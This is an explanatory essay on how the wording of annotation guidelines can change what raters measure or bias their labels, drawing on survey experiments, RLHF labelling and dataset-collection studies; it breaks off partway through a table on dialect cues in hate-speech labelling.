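# When Annotation Guidelines Define What Is Measured and When They Bias the Labels

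## What guidelines do, and when a change in labels is a bias

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that people, called raters, follow when they label data for machine learning. They usually contain definitions, examples and a rating question. In some projects, a language model does the rater's work. Developers use the resulting labels to train and test models. Labels for the same items often differ when the guidelines differ. This is called instruction sensitivity, and researchers can observe it without knowing its cause. A change in wording may have pushed raters towards an answer, or it may have changed the question they were answering.

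A hypothetical example shows both possibilities. Someone who has had a cold for three days asks a chatbot whether to get antibiotics. One answer reads: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work on viruses." A much longer answer opens with sympathy, gives the same advice on antibiotics, recommends rest and fluids, lists symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor, and adds that a cold is normally gone in four days. The last claim is wrong, because colds commonly last a week or more.

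A project could put any of these questions to its raters:

- "Which is more helpful?"
- "Which is more accurate?"
- "Which would you say is more helpful?"

A rater can pick the long answer as more helpful and the short one as more accurate without contradicting herself, because helpfulness and accuracy are different properties. But "Which is more helpful?" and "Which would you say is more helpful?" are about the same property, so she would contradict herself if she picked the long answer for the first question and the short one for the second.

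The construct is the property a project sets out to measure with its labels. The target is the version of a construct that one guideline asks raters to judge. Specification is wording that changes labels by determining the target, such as replacing "helpful" with "accurate". Framing bias is a change in labels caused by wording that leaves the target the same. If raters did answer the "would you say" question differently, that would be framing bias.

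### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The rater's choice between the two answers is a preference label, a record of which item a rater judged better. Developers use preference labels mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements of its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. They then train a reward model to score any output on how well it meets the criterion. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

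A typical reward model receives the user's question, the answers and the label, but not the instructions the raters read. If most raters chose the long answer on antibiotics, the reward model will tend to score similar answers highly, whether the raters chose it for being kind or for being thorough. Coyne counts the wording of instructions among the design decisions in RLHF, and observes that technical reports often explain such decisions only partially or not at all.

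RLHF also assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions in *Position* and doubt that every rating expresses a preference, but wording bears most directly on whether the task captures what it should. In their example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. On the antibiotics pair, a rater who looks for emotional support will choose the long answer, while a rater who looks for information has to weigh the list of symptoms against the mistake about four days. Both can be careful and consistent and still disagree, because the guideline doesn't specify which meaning of "helpful" to use.

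### Concepts, definitions, questions and scores

Political scientists have the same trouble with words such as "democracy". In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) proposed four levels, from a loose idea down to a number. Researchers choose a definition to turn the background concept into a systematized concept, devise a procedure to turn that into indicators, and apply the procedure to cases to produce scores. They can also move back up, for example by amending a definition after seeing odd scores.

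| Level | What it contains | In the antibiotics example | What a rewording can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The various meanings that people attach to a word | Everything that "helpful" can mean | Exchange one concept for another, such as "accurate" for "helpful" |
| Systematized concept | The formulation that a researcher or group adopts, usually with an explicit definition | "The more helpful answer is the one that better tells the patient what to do next" | Settle the target or change it |
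| Indicators | The procedure that produces scores | The rating question and the answer options | Shift answers while the target stays the same, or change how raters understand the target |
| Scores | The results for particular cases | 620 of 1,000 raters chose the long answer | Nothing directly; the wording acts through the other levels |

Adcock and Collier argue that one can judge the validity of a measurement only against a systematized concept. They take the case of Mexico before 2000, when the dominant party handed over power after losing the presidential election. If an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy, one critic may object to the measurement because the score does not fit the definition behind the index. Another may find the definition itself too narrow, perhaps because it covers elections and leaves out social equality. Checking the scores more carefully will not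 resolve this second objection, which is about the concept.

Looking back on this work, Adcock still recommends that researchers justify such choices by their goals and the context of their research, and stop treating the choices as true or false. Several definitions are usually defensible, but one that strays too far from a word's ordinary meaning will mislead readers. A developer who decides that an error of medical fact should outweigh any amount of kindness has chosen one definition of helpfulness over another. That choice does not make labels from the earlier guideline biased, although they may no longer suit the developer's purpose.

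Guidelines make the levels hard to separate because they put the definition and the question in the same document, and sometimes omit the definition. *The Missing Link*, a paper on how surveys define their concepts, treats question wording, answer options and instructions as parts of an operational definition, the rule a survey uses to measure an attribute. On that view, a rater who sees only "Which is more helpful?" has to infer the systematized concept from the indicator. Adding "to a worried patient" is a small edit to the question, but it may well lead the rater to judge emotional support instead of information.

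Guidelines can use the same key word and still require different judgments from raters. Coyne notes that an instruction to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits several different tasks. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to estimate other people's views. Deciding whether the output is so offensive that the system should be unable to produce it is a policy judgment. Someone who is not personally offended could answer yes to the first question and no to the second without contradiction.

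### Asking for the wrong thing and recording it wrongly

Survey researchers have separate names for failures at these levels. Their total survey error framework lists the ways a survey estimate can be wrong. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, adapt the framework to records of people's web browsing and keep three kinds of error that concern measurement. Specification error, their preferred term for what the older framework lists under validity, occurs when the question is about a different concept from the one the researcher wants to measure. Measurement error occurs when the question is about the right concept but the answer differs from the true value. Processing error occurs later, when staff code or edit the answers, and has little to do with wording.

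The antibiotics pair can illustrate both of the errors that involve wording. Suppose a hospital wants to know which answer is more accurate, but its guideline asks "Which is more helpful?" Every rater reads the question carefully and picks the long answer. The raters have made no mistake, but the hospital has made a specification error. Now suppose the hospital does want to know which answer is more helpful. Some raters find the short answer more helpful but click the long one because it appears first on the screen. This is measurement error, and it is systematic because it favours one position. *TED-On* (2019), an error framework for data from online platforms, reserves the word "bias" for this sort of systematic error. Random slips in both directions would make the labels less reliable without favouring either answer.

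The survey institute GESIS, however, uses "measurement error" for both kinds of failure. It gives the example of a researcher who wants to measure job satisfaction and asks, "Would you choose the same job if you could choose again?" The question does not perfectly cover the concept, since a person might say yes out of loyalty to a profession while disliking their present post. GESIS also counts the effect of a response scale as measurement error, as when some people choose the extremes of an 11-point scale and others avoid them, though both groups would use a 5-point scale in the same way. The remedies differ, because the job question needs to be replaced or supplemented, while the question with the 11-point scale may only need a different scale.

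Any usable guideline has to specify a target, and a specification error occurs only if that target differs from the one the guideline's designers wanted. Identifying the error therefore requires knowing what they wanted. Researchers seem to examine this less often than the accuracy of answers. In *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a review of research on telephone surveys, only a few of the articles measured validity, and those did so indirectly. Of the fifteen studies that explicitly investigated measurement, thirteen dealt with factual questions about behaviour and events.

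With opinions, it is harder to tell whether a difference is an error. Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, argues that survey researchers often treat a difference as error when the true values may differ. He gives the example of water, which boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit at sea level but at 202 in Denver, where the air pressure is lower. A thermometer that shows 202 in boiling water in Denver is therefore correct. He also cites the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the American public. In 2008, 25.4% of respondents wanted more spending on "welfare", while 70.2% wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor". If both questions measure the same true value, at least one measures it badly, whereas if they measure related but different values, the gap of almost 45 points need not contain any error. Smith suggests a broader name, total survey measurement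 variation, for error and true variation together.

Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* treats questions about "welfare" and "aid for the poor" as questions about different things. This seems at least partly right, because a person can object to existing welfare programmes and still want the state to help poor people.

The same textbook reports an experiment that is harder to explain this way. Respondents had to say whether individuals or social conditions were more to blame for crime. With one form of the question about 60% blamed individuals more, and with another about 60% blamed social conditions more, which leaves at most about 40% of the second group blaming individuals more. If the two groups were comparable and both forms asked for the same comparison, the form of the question changed the verdict of at least about 20% of respondents. This inference depends heavily on the second assumption.

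### Why a framing effect presupposes equivalence

The same condition is explicit in research on decision-making. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments made the term "framing" familiar, used invariance as their standard for rational choice, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. As an example of a violation, Ghafouri and colleagues mention that people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". Under either description, ninety of a hundred patients live and ten die, so no fact about survival can justify accepting an operation under one description and refusing it under the other.

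A change in people's choices is a framing effect only if the descriptions they were given are equivalent, meaning that the change in wording gave them no reason to choose differently. Without that equivalence, the choices are not inconsistent. For example, a patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate and refuses one with an 80% survival rate is responding to a difference between the operations.

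In labelling, two wordings are equivalent if they set the same target, so that a consistent rater should answer both alike. "Which is more helpful?" and "Which would you say is more helpful?" are equivalent on the ordinary reading, but arithmetic can't prove it, as it can for survival and mortality rates. Someone could object that "would you say" calls for a quick personal impression and the plainer question for a considered verdict, and anyone who accepts that objection will no longer expect identical labels. Even the survival figures leave some room for argument. A patient may suspect that a doctor who speaks of survival favours the operation and that one who speaks of mortality has doubts, even though the numbers are equivalent.

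### One difference, two explanations

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adapts the classical model of measurement error to labelling. In its simplest form the classical model treats a recorded value as the sum of a true value and an error. To cover changes of wording, the true value has to be free to vary with the guideline. For a guideline *g*, let *T(g)* be the share of raters who would choose the long answer if they all judged the target of *g* without distortion. Let *B(g)* be the amount by which the wording shifts that share while the target stays fixed. With enough raters for random slips to average out, the share that a project observes is

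*S(g) = T(g) + B(g)*

and the difference between two guidelines is

*S(g₁) − S(g₂) = [T(g₁) − T(g₂)] + [B(g₁) − B(g₂)]*.

The bracket with *T* is the effect of specification, and the bracket with *B* is framing bias. If the wordings are equivalent, the bracket with *T* is zero and the whole difference is framing bias. But the labels let us calculate only the left-hand side of the equation. A large effect of specification can hide a framing bias in the opposite direction, and two guidelines with different targets can produce the same share by coincidence.

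Suppose that 62% of raters choose the long answer when the question is "Which is more helpful?", and that 54% choose it when one project changes the question to "Which would you say is more helpful?" Another project changes the original question to "Which is more helpful to a reader in a hurry?" and finds the same eight-point drop. The second project's drop may be exactly what its new target calls for, since a short answer suits a reader in a hurry. The drop in the first project is framing bias, provided that the ordinary reading is correct. A larger sample would measure both drops more precisely but would not help to show which one is bias.

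For factual matters, a project can sometimes look up the true value. Smith gives car ownership as an example of a well-defined concept. Different questions may record it more or less accurately, and a vehicle register could show which question does better. He defines the true value of an attitude as the response a person would give without mismeasurement, but concedes that nobody can document it from outside. He also quotes the survey methodologist Robert Groves, who remarked in 1987 that most research on question wording did not claim to study measurement error and recorded only that the distribution of responses had changed. Most judgements of helpfulness, like attitudes, cannot be checked against an outside record. The drop of eight points establishes instruction sensitivity, but the labels alone do not show whether the two wordings were equivalent, because that depends on what the wordings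 asked.

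## Survey questions: "forbid" versus "not allow", and interviewers who explain terms

Survey researchers have experimented with question wording since at least the 1940s. In one of their best-known cases, people answered differently depending on whether a question said "forbid" or "not allow", although they seem to have been reporting the same attitude. In another, people understood identical questions differently, and their answers changed when interviewers could explain the terms.

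### Rugg's experiment and its replications

In 1941 Donald Rugg published a test of two wordings of a question about free speech. CBS News describes it as a split-ballot experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of the sample gets one wording and the other half gets another. One half heard, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow".

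*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that 62% of Rugg's respondents answered "no" to the first question and 46% answered "yes" to the second. These shares should match, since anyone who thinks the country should not allow such speeches would seem to be committed to forbidding them. If the two halves were comparable, at least 16% of respondents would have refused to allow the speeches without agreeing to forbid them.

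Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, compare "no" to forbidding with "yes" to allowing and report a gap of 21 points. This differs slightly from the gap between "yes" to forbidding and "no" to allowing. The two gaps would be equal if everyone had answered yes or no, so the difference presumably comes from how each count treats people without an opinion.

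Many researchers have repeated the experiment, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in their 1981 book on question wording. Klein and colleagues included it in a project that reran 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. They found a larger effect than Rugg's, and it was statistically significant in all but one of the samples. But Kamoen and colleagues report that the size and even the direction of the effect vary with the question and the study. In a meta-analysis, the Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman found a large average effect with a wide spread, so a few experiments should show the opposite effect. The effect varies too much for anyone to convert "forbid" percentages into "not allow" percentages by adding a fixed number of points.

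Other pairs of opposites don't follow a simple rule either. People say "no" disproportionately often to both the "forbid" and the "allow" question, but Kamoen and colleagues note that earlier studies of other pairs more often found a tendency to agree with both. Their own twelve experiments, with about 200 people in each, are closer to data labelling because readers rated texts, using thirteen pairs of adjectives such as "clear" and "unclear". For five of the pairs, an effect of wording held up across the studies, and readers were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text about 0.6 points more personal, on a scale of roughly seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was.

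### Testing whether two questions measure the same attitude

Rugg's percentages show instruction sensitivity, but there are two possible explanations for it. People may have a single attitude to the speeches but need stronger opposition to say "yes, forbid" than to say "no, do not allow". Or the two verbs may raise different issues. "Forbid" might make people think of police and penalties, and someone can detest a speech but also distrust a state that punishes speakers.

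To separate these explanations, Holleman (1999) asked in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* whether the asymmetry arises when people find their attitude to an issue or when they turn it into an answer option. Comparing percentages could not settle this, so she studied correlations in two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups.

The basic test has four steps:

1. Have the same people answer questions in both wordings, and give each person a score for each wording. Several questions per wording, or answer scales with several points, work better than a single yes or no.
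2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.
3. Estimate the reliability of each set, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not random slips. One way is to put the same wording to the same people twice and correlate the results.
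4. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

With *r* for the observed correlation and *R₁* and *R₂* for the reliabilities, the calculation is

*corrected correlation = r / √(R₁ × R₂)*.

The division corrects for random slips, which weaken a correlation. Slips on the "forbid" question are unrelated to slips on the "allow" question, so they add to the spread of both sets of scores but not to what the two sets have in common. Even if both wordings measured exactly the same attitude, the expected observed correlation would be only √(R₁ × R₂). The corrected figure is the observed correlation as a fraction of that value.

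Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observed correlation is 0.42 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The product of the reliabilities is also 0.42, and its square root is about 0.65. Dividing the observed correlation by this square root gives a corrected correlation of about 0.65. Random slips alone would have lowered a perfect correlation to about 0.65, but the observed correlation is lower, so the two wordings would appear to measure related but different things.

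A correlation can separate the two explanations because it does not change when everyone's score moves by the same amount. The table shows how five imaginary people rate their opposition to the speeches on a seven-point scale, with no random error. The last two columns show two possible results for the "forbid" wording.

| Person | "Not allow" wording | "Forbid" wording, if only the threshold moves | "Forbid" wording, if the target differs |
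|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation with the "not allow" scores | | 1 | 0 |

The average falls by one point in both cases. When only the threshold moves, each person needs a little more opposition to give the same rating, but E is still the most opposed and A the least. When the target differs, A has the lowest score with one wording and the highest with the other. Raising everyone's threshold cannot reorder people this way, so A must be responding to something in the "forbid" question that is absent from the other. A shift in averages with a corrected correlation near 1 therefore suggests a moved threshold, while a low corrected correlation suggests different targets.

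Yes-or-no answers can make the test misleading. Suppose the five people have the attitudes in the "not allow" column, anyone at 4 or above says "do not allow", and only someone at 6 says "forbid". Three people would then not allow the speeches, and one would forbid them. The correlation between these answers is only about 0.41, even though a single attitude produced all of them. Correcting for unreliability will not help, because the answers contain no random error. A researcher who has only yes-or-no answers therefore needs a statistical model that accounts for the different thresholds, or enough questions to build a graded score.

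### What Holleman found

Holleman concluded from both experiments that "forbid" and "allow" questions are congeneric, meaning that they measure the same underlying variable. *Alternative Equation Formats*, a page of SAS software documentation, defines the congeneric model as one in which the two underlying factors have a correlation of exactly 1. Individual questions may still reflect the attitude more or less strongly and contain different amounts of random error. According to Holleman, people bring similar attitudes to both questions but express them differently on the answer scale.

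Other studies suggest why the two wordings get different answers. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attributed the asymmetry to indifferent people, who say "no" to both questions because they want the government neither to forbid something nor to allow it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. A related explanation is that people with moderate views find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme. Holleman's *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (2006) reported ten further experiments, in which this explained only part of the effect. Answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, which made "allow" questions less homogeneous measures of the attitude.

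Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, built a model of how people answer, fitted it to answers to "allow" questions, and tested its predictions on answers to "forbid" questions. In the model, the asymmetry comes from a higher threshold for "forbid" answers, and the size of the effect depends on the respondent and the issue. The model predicted both answers and response times.

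Eye-tracking studies of positive and negative questions also place much of the difficulty late in the answering process. Kamoen and co-authors found that people took equally long to read both kinds of question the first time, but went back to the negative ones more often. *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*, a later study, found that negative words took slightly longer on first reading, but that the larger differences came when people reread the negative questions, especially if they then answered "no". This fits difficulty choosing an answer better than difficulty understanding the question, though reading time is only indirect evidence of what a reader is doing.

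Based on these studies, the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" looks mostly like framing bias. Both wordings appear to measure the same attitude, but the verb changes how opposed a person must be before choosing an answer.

Forbidding may still be a stronger act than not allowing. A person might want the government neither to ban a speech nor to give it official permission, and could consistently answer "no" to both questions. This difference matters most when a survey is used to estimate a percentage. If legislators want to know how many people support a proposed ban, the strength of "forbid" is part of what they want to measure, and counting "no" answers to the "allow" question would overstate support. Holleman's correlations do not rule this out, because they concern the attitude behind the answers, not how strong that attitude must be before someone supports a ban.

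A researcher who wants to know which people are more opposed to such speeches than others can use either question, as long as everyone gets the same one. But neither 62% nor 46% is obviously the true share of opponents, because opposition comes in degrees and the correlations do not show how much opposition should count as a "yes".

### Same words or same meaning

In the second case, an interviewer can change what a question means to a respondent without changing how they read it out. Schober, Conrad and Fricker, in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, describe two opposing ideas of a standardized interview. Under one, every respondent should hear the same words and decide alone what they mean. If a respondent asks what a term covers, the interviewer may repeat the question or reply "whatever it means to you", but may not explain the term. Under the other,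 every respondent should understand the question as its designers intended, even if the interviewer has to depart from the script.

Those who want every respondent to hear the same wording argue that interviewers who never explain anything have little opportunity to mislead, and they rely on pretesting to make sure that people will understand the questions. Others want each question to mean the same thing to everyone, and they doubt that pretesting is enough because the same words can mean different things to different people, as Conrad and Schober (2000) observe in *Clarifying Question Meaning*.

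Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, compared the two approaches in an experiment. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, an earlier paper by Conrad and Schober, describes the design. Twenty-two interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews with people in a laboratory. They asked each person twelve questions from government surveys on employment, housing and purchases. Those surveys had published official definitions of the key terms.

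Respondents answered from fictional scenarios (floor plans, purchase receipts and short descriptions) rather than from their own lives, which the researchers could not have checked. The researchers knew the correct answer to every question under the official definitions. The interviewers never saw the scenarios, so they could not work out the answers in advance.

For each respondent, half of the scenarios were simple and half were complicated. One question was "How many half bathrooms are there in this house?" In the simple version, the floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which anyone familiar with the term would count as a half bathroom. In the complicated version, the room had only one fixture. The official definition requires two, so this room did not count, but the question did not include that definition. Other complicated scenarios also depended on definitions missing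 from the question. For example, a person who babysits for several families has one job under the official definition, although a respondent could reasonably count several.

All the interviewers studied the definitions for about an hour. The researchers then trained eleven of them, chosen at random, to read each question exactly as written and never explain a term. They trained the other eleven to read the question the same way and then say whatever would help the respondent understand it as the designers intended. This second group could explain a definition without being asked, and the researchers also encouraged that group's respondents to ask for help. The experiment therefore compared two ways of interviewing and did not isolate the effect of the explanation.

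| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers, simple scenarios | Correct answers, complicated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the question | 97% | 28% |
| Read the question and explain terms | 98% | 87% |

Nearly everyone answered correctly about the simple scenarios in either kind of interview. Accuracy on the complicated ones was 59 percentage points higher when interviewers could explain terms.

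### Why the explanations count as specification

A respondent who counted the room with one fixture had read the floor plan correctly and recorded the answer she intended, but her idea of a half bathroom differed from the government's. The explanation replaced her idea with the official definition, and the correct answer changed with it. This is specification, because the explanation settled which rooms she was supposed to count. The question's wording stayed the same throughout, so identical wording had not ensured that respondents were counting the same thing.

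The follow-up by Schober and colleagues offers some evidence that respondents needed the relevant part of a definition, and that a longer conversation alone did little to help them by making them more careful. Interviewers gave an explanation in 272 cases, and in 26 of these they read out only parts of a definition that had no bearing on the scenario. Respondents were right in 10 of those 26 cases (38%), which is not much better than the 27% who were right without any explanation, though the number of cases is small.

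### Whether interviewers lead respondents

The main objection to this method is that interviewers who are free to say anything can influence the answers. They may get the definition wrong or reveal which answer they expect. If each interviewer explains a term differently, respondents will again interpret the question differently, depending on who interviews them. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, concede that their method cannot guarantee that interviewers behave uniformly, just as standard wording cannot guarantee that respondents understand a question the same way.

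The objection covers two kinds of influence. An interviewer who tells a respondent that a half bathroom needs two fixtures changes what she is counting. If the interviewer says instead that most people in such houses answer "one", that pushes her towards a number without changing the definition, which would be framing bias. Whether letting interviewers explain terms does more good than harm depends on how often they do each of these, and how often they get the definition wrong.

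Errors were rare in the original experiment. Conrad and Schober examined the cases in which interviewers gave explicit information. Both the information and the answer were correct in 87% of these cases, and in another 6% the information was accurate but the answer was wrong. In the remaining 7%, interviewers said something inaccurate, but respondents still answered correctly more than half the time. Although interviewers could not see the scenarios, they gave information mostly when it was needed, in 90% of the complicated cases and about 3% of the simple ones.

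These interviewers had just been trained and were working from clear official definitions, so explaining terms might work less well in an ordinary survey. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this objection in a national face-to-face survey. They measured how similar the answers were among people who had the same interviewer, because such similarity would suggest that interviewers were shaping the responses. Letting interviewers explain terms improved the quality of the answers and increased this similarity only rarely and slightly. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory figures because the study used a real survey and measured the effect that critics feared.

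In their follow-up, Schober and colleagues tested three ways of limiting how interviewers explain terms. One group read out official definitions only on request, another explained them in their own words on request, and a third read them out whenever respondents seemed to need them. With complicated scenarios, accuracy in all three groups fell between the results for the two original methods. Across the experiments, it mattered more whether interviewers offered help without being asked than whether they used their own words. People who misunderstand a term often don't realize it, so they don't ask. The same is likely true of a rater who is sure what "helpful" means, which is a reason to show every rater the definition instead of leaving it in an appendix for those who have doubts.

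The median interview lasted 3.4 minutes when interviewers only read the questions, between 7 and 8 minutes with the three intermediate methods, and 11.5 minutes when interviewers could explain freely. Conrad and Schober think the extra time may be worthwhile if complicated cases are common, or if nobody knows how common they are. They would limit interviewers to reading the questions only if researchers can demonstrate that the questions fit people's circumstances in a straightforward way.

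In these experiments, an answer counted as accurate if it matched a definition that a government agency had chosen. An interviewer could explain "helpful" to a rater just as these interviewers explained "half bathroom". But researchers could score the rater's answers as right or wrong only if the project had also decided which answers its definition required.

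## Hints in the instructions: a repeated word, example answers and a note on dialect

Interviewers who explained "half bathroom" changed what people counted. Guidelines can also change the data when the stated task stays the same, because people pick up hints from the surrounding text. In two projects that collected text for training and testing models, people copied a word or a question pattern that had nothing to do with their task. In a third case, researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and it is much harder to tell whether this biased the raters or helped them.

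In the first two cases, people wrote text instead of labelling it, so the instructions changed the items themselves. The distinction between specification and framing bias still applies, because we can ask whether the instructions changed what people were supposed to write.

### A word that spread from the guidelines to the users

CCPE-M is a dataset of spoken conversations in which people explain what kinds of films they prefer and why. Its creators used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person playing a digital assistant typed the questions, software read them aloud, and the user answered by voice.

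Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, traced the word "like" from the assistants' guidelines into the conversations. Forms of "like" made up 20 of the guidelines' 324 words and appeared in more than half of the sentences. The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users replied with the verb "like".

"Like" is an ordinary verb for talking about films, so these counts alone do not show copying. Hansen and Søgaard therefore ran a small experiment in which online workers imagined being asked what films they "like", "love" or "prefer". The researchers collected 40 answers for each verb. Workers were significantly more likely to use a verb if it had appeared in their question.

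To test whether this affected models, the researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize sentences that express a preference for a film, a genre or a person. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They replaced the verb "like" in 219 places in the test sentences, and also tested the model on 211 sentences from Reddit, only 15 of which contained the verb. Finally, they repeated the tests after replacing about a fifth of the uses of "like" in the training data with phrases from a thesaurus.

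| Test sentences | F1, original training data | F1, training data with fewer uses of "like" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit comments | 65.9 | 67.5 |

Replacing "like" with the longest phrase caused the largest drop, 5.3 points. Replacing it with "love" caused a drop of only a quarter of a point, so the length and oddness of the other phrases may explain much of their effect. Those phrases are also not exact synonyms, since a film can deeply affect someone who hated it. But training on varied data reversed most of the largest drop, which suggests that the model had come to rely on "like".

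The drop on Reddit was 13.2 points, and the varied training data recovered only about 1.6 of them. Reddit comments differ from spoken conversations in many other ways, so the repeated word probably explains a small part of this drop. But Hansen and Søgaard did not intend the thesaurus phrases as a complete remedy, and better training data might have recovered more.

The order of instructions had an effect too. Taskmaster-1 is a dataset that includes conversations about booking cinema tickets, and its creators used two sets of guidelines. The film title came before the city in 75% of the conversations when the guidelines put it first, and in 57% with the other guidelines.

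### Patterns that workers copied from examples

Many datasets for testing language models consist of questions that online workers wrote after reading a short task description and a few examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 of these datasets. They read each set of examples, looking for repeated phrases of two or more words. After merging similar phrases, they took the most frequent one as the dominant pattern and searched for it in the workers' questions.

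On average, 72.7% of the examples and about 60.5% of the collected items followed the dominant pattern of their dataset. In MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, all three examples about the duration of events contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions about duration. Some patterns were more common in what workers wrote than in the examples. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell what an expression refers to, about 36% of the examples but almost 60% of the questions asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name".

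Some of this overlap would occur without any copying. In several datasets, the dominant pattern was "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their datasets with the questions people naturally ask, because they knew of no suitable collection.

A small experiment with ten participants compared instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about duration when the instructions included examples and in 38% when they did not. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that "how long" is common even without examples and that the examples made it more common.

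To measure the effect on test scores, the researchers split seven of the datasets into questions with and without the dominant pattern. The table gives average F1 scores for two sizes of T5, a language model of that period.

| Model | Training questions | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Only those with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
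| Larger T5 | Only those with the pattern | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Smaller T5 | All | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| Larger T5 | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that such patterns inflate test scores and that larger models are generally less sensitive to them. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. The averages for the smaller T5 include a different model's results on DROP, a dataset of numerical questions, where the gap after training only on questions with the pattern was by far the largest. The averages for the larger T5 leave DROP out. With BART, another language model, the larger and smaller versions both lost roughly 10% after training on all the questions.

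Questions without the pattern might also be harder, but the results for DROP are evidence against this being the full explanation. The model scored 31.8 on these questions after training only on questions with the pattern, and 78.9 after training on all the questions, which was slightly better than its score on questions with the pattern. But the pattern in DROP was "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns", which determines the kind of answer as well as the phrasing, so workers who copied it were covering a narrower part of the task.

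Language models can copy examples too. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025), researchers gave two small models skewed example records on reoffending and asked for realistic new ones. The models reproduced the skew even without an instruction to imitate the examples.

### Unrelated cues and relevant information

Hansen and Søgaard point out that guidelines are supposed to influence the people who read them, and they use "guideline bias" only for influence that nobody intended. One way to identify this bias is to add the copied feature to the task description and ask whether anyone would have wanted it there.

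For CCPE-M, the description would become "Explain your film preferences, using the verb 'like'." The verb requirement is unnecessary, because a user who says that she adores *Terminator 2* has also told the assistant her preference. For MC-TACO, the description would become "Write a question about how long an event lasts, and use the words 'how long'." But "What is the duration of the match?" would test the same knowledge. The repeated word and the repeated pattern are therefore artifacts of the instructions.

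Not all influence from examples is bias. Examples for Quoref also show workers that a question should require the reader to work out what an expression refers to. Workers who copy that feature are doing the task, even if they also copy the phrase "What is the name" from the same example.

A hint in a guideline can likewise be relevant information, which gives a rater a reason to change her answer, or a cue unrelated to the target, which doesn't. Suppose she has to decide which of the two answers about antibiotics is more accurate. Printing the short answer in bold has no bearing on its accuracy. But if the guideline includes the fact that colds commonly last a week or more, she has a good reason to reject the long answer, which gives the duration as four days. Either hint might raise the share of raters who choose the short answer by ten points, but only the bold print would be a source of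 framing bias.

### A note on the author's dialect

African American English is a dialect of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among Black Americans but not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets and found that tweets in this dialect were more likely to have labels such as "offensive" or "abusive". A model they trained on one collection flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers.

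These figures assume that the original labels were right about which tweets were inoffensive. To test the labelling, the researchers asked new raters to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions. In the control condition, 110 raters saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw a line giving the tweet's dialect, as estimated by software. A third group of 81 saw the tweet with its author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five labels per condition. Raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows the "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

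| What raters saw | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
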